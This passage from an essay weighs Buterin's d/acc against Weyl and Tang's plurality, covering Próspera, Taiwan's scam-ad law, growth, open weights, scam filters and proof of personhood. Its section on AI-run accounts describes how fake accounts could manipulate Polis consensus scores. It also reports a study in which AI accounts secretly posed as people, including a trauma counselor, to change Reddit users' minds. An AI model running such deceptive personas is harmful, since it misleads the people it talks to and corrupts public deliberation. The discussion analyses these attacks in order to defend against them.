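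Próspera is a harder test because it affects outsiders. It had only about 100 residents when Buterin visited, and he reports that it voluntarily pays 12 percent of its tax revenue to the Honduran government. He argues that building something small in a corner is the least risky way for powerful people to try out a political idea, and far safer than taking over a government, which he fears some people in Silicon Valley now want to do. But Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the company that runs Próspera responded with a claim for nearly $11 billion, close to a third of the country's annual economic output. So a tiny zone can create a large liability for people who never chose to join it. Buterin thinks countries should not be able to cancel a zone suddenly. He also suggests that Próspera add voice to exit by using newer tools to learn what local people want before they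 turn against it.

Buterin had already written in 2022 that the freedom to leave "is not sufficient" for very large systems, because people lose so much by leaving the place where everyone else is, as quoted in *How to keep things alive past their founders*. Nobody could opt out of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by scattering particles in the atmosphere. Buterin thinks plurality may offer the best hope of governing it without leaving the decision to a few powerful countries.

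### Compulsion and Taiwan's scam law

Taiwan's law on scam ads relies on identity checks for advertisers, liability for platforms and the power to restrict their traffic. In 2025, Buterin described liability as naturally friendly to d/acc and cited Taiwan as an example. But in the same essay, he listed identity checks and surveillance among the harms that badly placed liability for AI could cause. In Taiwan, identity checks were part of the goal. Tang said in May 2026 that one group in the assembly had proposed slowing a foreign platform's videos by a further 1 percent for each day it ignored the rules, and restoring full speed once it agreed to check its customers' identities.

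d/acc can probably accept the checks on advertisers. In a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin objected to the usual remedies for misinformation because they assume an authority that knows what is true. A rule about who paid for an ad needs no such authority. It also applies only to people who pay to reach strangers, so readers and ordinary users can stay anonymous.

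Liability is harder to accept, because someone has to decide what counts as a scam. Buterin considers fraud one of the clearer kinds of hostile information, but he points out that some Bitcoin supporters would call Ethereum a scam. If a platform may owe victims their losses for leaving an ad up but owes nothing for taking it down, it has a reason to remove doubtful ads along with fraudulent ones. Taiwanese officials confirmed only about half of the public's reports as fraud, so if platforms removed everything people reported, about half of the removals would be unconfirmed.

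The power to slow or block a platform conflicts most with d/acc. Buterin suggests judging a proposed world authority by imagining that a randomly chosen major government would control it. Many people would trust Taiwan to slow down a company that profits from fraud, but far fewer would want every government to have that power, since some would use it against platforms that carry criticism of them.

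Buterin has become more willing to consider compulsion. In the 2024 interview, he feared that pausing AI would require something close to a world government, which people would then try to seize for their own purposes. By January 2025 he would consider a worldwide limit on computing power, provided nobody could exempt an ally. Taiwan's law has no comparable safeguard, because officials choose which company to restrict. Taiwan relies instead on a legislature that can change the law, courts that can review it and voters who can replace the government. That may be enough in Taiwan, but d/acc is also meant for places where elections and courts fail.

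### Fast growth and shared ownership

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang hope that better cooperation could raise economic output by 10 percent, add a percentage point to the growth rate and extend human life by two decades. Buterin considers these goals ambitious for the next ten years, but he wants a future "10000x better than the present". After a century, an economy that grew by 3 percent a year would be about 2.7 times as large as one that grew by 2 percent.

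Buterin sees why much faster growth might threaten a plural society. Suppose two countries start at sizes 1 and 1.1. If both grow by 10 percent a year, the larger one stays 10 percent ahead forever. But suppose growth speeds up with size, so that a country grows at a rate of 10 percent a year at size 1 and 20 percent at size 2. A country that starts at size s then follows this formula:

Size after t years = s / (1 − 0.1 × s × t)

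After five years, the larger country is 22 percent ahead. After nine years, the two countries' sizes are 110 and 10, so the one that started 10 percent larger is now 11 times as large.

Buterin argues that plural rules could prevent this. Anyone who built something very powerful would own only part of it, and quadratic funding would help pay for things everyone can use. The result depends heavily on how much people have to share. If the two countries pool a fifth of their gains and divide the pool equally, the leader still pulls ahead until it is nearly eight times as large as the other. They have to pool about half of their gains to stop the lead from growing. Real economies are more complicated, but a modest sharing rule may limit the concentration of power without preventing it.

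Someone also has to enforce the rule on the leader. According to EconoTimes, Buterin doubted in November 2026 that national plans to share AI's wealth would give people in other countries an enforceable claim. The same doubt applies to plural property. If an American company built superintelligence, a farmer in Kenya would own a share of it only if the United States agreed. Countries could adopt such rules while they are still roughly equal, but a country far ahead of the rest could ignore them. Buterin's argument therefore works for growth within one legal system and is much weaker for a race between countries.

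Buterin's more recent answer is to stop anyone from getting far ahead, partly by making the weights of AI models public. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. He thinks publishing them would reduce the advantage of companies that keep their weights private and give more people defensive tools.

This is hard to reconcile with Tang's position. In the Japanese television interview of September 2026, published by SayIt, Tang said that society's ability to check AI was not keeping pace with what AI could do. Tang thinks a system that can do anything is the hardest kind to check, and prefers models trained for one purpose, such as predicting how proteins fold. Nobody can recall a general-purpose model once its weights are public. Delaying the release of the weights until outsiders have tested the model would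 meet part of Tang's concern, but its maker would have sole use of it until then.

### Being right and being agreed with

The voting rule that Weyl and Tang favor measures how independently people vote. It would count 100 people who vote alike as 10, whether they are all following one politician or are scientists who have read the same evidence. Covid, Buterin's main example of a central authority's failure, shows how the rule could help at one time and do harm at another. Early in 2020, it would have reduced the weight of the many health agencies that repeated the World Health Organization's view, which would have helped the scientists who already thought the virus was airborne. Once most experts agreed with those scientists, it would have reduced the experts' weight.

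Prediction markets pay people for being right whether or not anyone agrees with them. When Elon Musk declared in 2024 that civil war in Britain was inevitable, bettors on Polymarket put the chance at 3 percent, which was a much better guide than Musk's claim. Buterin thought even 3 percent was far too high and bet against it. Few people have a reason to correct such a price, because a person who pays 97 cents for a bet that returns a dollar earns only about 3 percent. If the market takes a year to settle, a savings account may pay more.

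A prediction market also needs someone to decide which bets won. If people had bet in 2020 on whether Covid was airborne, the obvious choice would have been the World Health Organization.

Buterin would like to combine the two approaches. A prediction market could run alongside a Polis-style discussion, with more weight given to the reasons of people who have forecast well in the past. He also suggests adding markets to Community Notes, so that skilled forecasters flag likely candidates for a note sooner. That would help when raters on both sides will eventually agree, but it would not have helped with the false claims of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. No note on those claims won support from both sides, so a good forecaster would have bet against one appearing.

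The community labels that *Prosocial Media* proposes leave the same problem unsolved, because they would show readers who believes a claim but not whether it is true.

### Filters on the phone

In May 2024 Google announced an Android feature that would analyze phone calls in real time and warn people who seemed to be talking to a scammer. The analysis would stay on the phone, so no company or government would receive the conversation. Buterin considered this exactly the kind of technology d/acc should promote. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected that it could lead to phones that scan for other things, such as signs that someone is seeking an abortion. Keeping the analysis on the phone does not fully answer her objection, because an update could change what the phone scans for or who receives the results.

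Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that examines incoming notifications on the user's phone. It picks out important messages and warns about scams, with separate filters for web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Users can turn each filter on or off, so someone who distrusts the rumor filter can remove it and keep the others. Buterin calls this "granular freedom of exit". But one company makes all the filters, and he would prefer an open marketplace built into the phone's operating system.

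Buterin is close to Weyl on this dispute, and the design addresses part of Whittaker's objection, because a company could not easily impose a new filter on users who were free to refuse it. But a government could still order phone makers to keep a particular filter on, and an app that reads every notification is an attractive target for hackers. Letting users turn the filter off also weakens the protection. A scammer who has persuaded a man to transfer his savings can probably persuade him to switch off the warning first. A one-day waiting period before the scam filter turned off would help, but it would limit the user's freedom somewhat.

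An example from Tang's family shows how much skill such choices can require. Tang's father began using ChatGPT to discuss his health and other subjects, and found that it kept generating ideas close to midnight, including unscientific cures. With their parents' consent, Tang and a younger brother set up an alternative on a home computer, which their father can message through the family's Signal group. Their mother's test was that they had built it wrong if it made him more dependent on chatbots.

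Tang admits that not every family could do this, and compares the solution to public water systems, which spare people from digging their own wells. People who rely on a public service for self-defense also need a say in how it is run, so this part of d/acc may need plurality if it is to work for ordinary families.

### AI-run accounts

Open participation tools can fail badly when many of the participants are not people. In the earlier Polis example, with groups of 80 and 20, statement Y had 70 percent support and a consensus score of 0.47. Suppose someone adds 30 AI-run accounts that all reject Y. Its support falls to 54 percent, which is still a majority. But if the software treats the new accounts as a third group, the formula multiplies Y's consensus score by 1/32, reducing it to about 0.015.

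The accounts could also pretend to belong to the group of 20 by voting as it does on everything except statement X, which the large group likes and the small one rejects. If all 30 accounts supported X, its score would rise from 0.13 to 0.61, while Y's would stay at about 0.48. Because bridging protects small groups from a majority, it also gives a great deal of power to anyone who can fake a small group.

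Language models can make fake participants persuasive. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, some while posing as people such as a trauma counselor. According to the researchers' draft results, the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The researchers did not publish the study after the forum's moderators objected. The study did not test whether accounts are more persuasive when they support one another.

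Tang's example of coordinated personas is an attack on a small software library, discovered in March 2024. A contributor called Jia Tan spent two years winning the trust of the library's overworked maintainer, while other accounts pressured him. Jia Tan then inserted a backdoor that could have given attackers access to a large part of the internet. Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that logging in took half a second longer than usual and was able to trace the cause because the code was open.

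Tang describes the attack as the work of a "malicious AI swarm" but also says that language models only possibly helped. The attack began before ChatGPT existed, so it is better evidence that coordinated false personas work than that AI ran them. AI could reduce the labor such attacks require. A team of people needed two years to deceive one maintainer, whereas AI agents might befriend hundreds at the same time.

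### Proof of personhood

The usual proposal for keeping out fake accounts is proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Worldcoin's system, now called World ID, had passed 10 million users by mid-2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*. It scans a person's iris to check that they have not enrolled before. Their phone then stores a secret number and combines it with each website's name to make a code for that site. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof shows that the code belongs to someone who has enrolled, without revealing anything else. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site receives the same code again, but two sites cannot compare their codes to find out that they share a user.

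In June 2025 Buterin argued that this still carries risks. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* quotes him as tracing them to the attempt to give each person exactly one identity. Coinlive reports that the risks he named included loss of privacy, coercion and errors. For example, a teacher might now have one account in her own name and an anonymous one for discussing her illness, and she would have to give one up if the site allowed only one account per person. An employer or a border officer could also force her to reveal her secret number and then work out her code on every site. If the system wrongly rejected her iris scan, she could lose access to all these sites.

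Charging money for accounts would avoid these problems, but Buterin considers wealth an inadequate test for many purposes, because it would give rich people more votes. He prefers "pluralistic identity", in which people can prove who they are in several ways and no single system dominates. This is close to the system of vouchers that Weyl and Tang proposed, so plurality and d/acc largely share a remedy.

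Circles, a basic income project on Ethereum, lets anyone open as many accounts as they like, and each account creates one coin an hour. But people accept coins only from accounts connected to them through a chain of trust, so a fake account's coins are worthless to anyone outside its chain. An election cannot work this way, because everyone has to accept the same count.

The attack on the software library also shows a weakness in vouching. Jia Tan had earned the maintainer's trust through two years of apparently useful work, so the maintainer could honestly have vouched for him. Iris scans do not fully solve the problem either, because people could rent their accounts to an AI operator.

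Random selection protects a mini-public better, because organizers decide whom to invite. But a low response rate helps attackers. Taiwan's ministry received 1,760 valid replies to the 200,000 text messages it sent in 2024. An attacker who secretly controlled one in every thousand phone numbers would have received about 200 of the messages and, by answering them all, could have supplied about a tenth of the replies. With one number in a hundred, the attacker could have supplied more than half. The ministry could prevent this by checking the identities of the few hundred people it selects. That would require much less personal information than a permanent digital identity for everyone who might want to take part in politics online.
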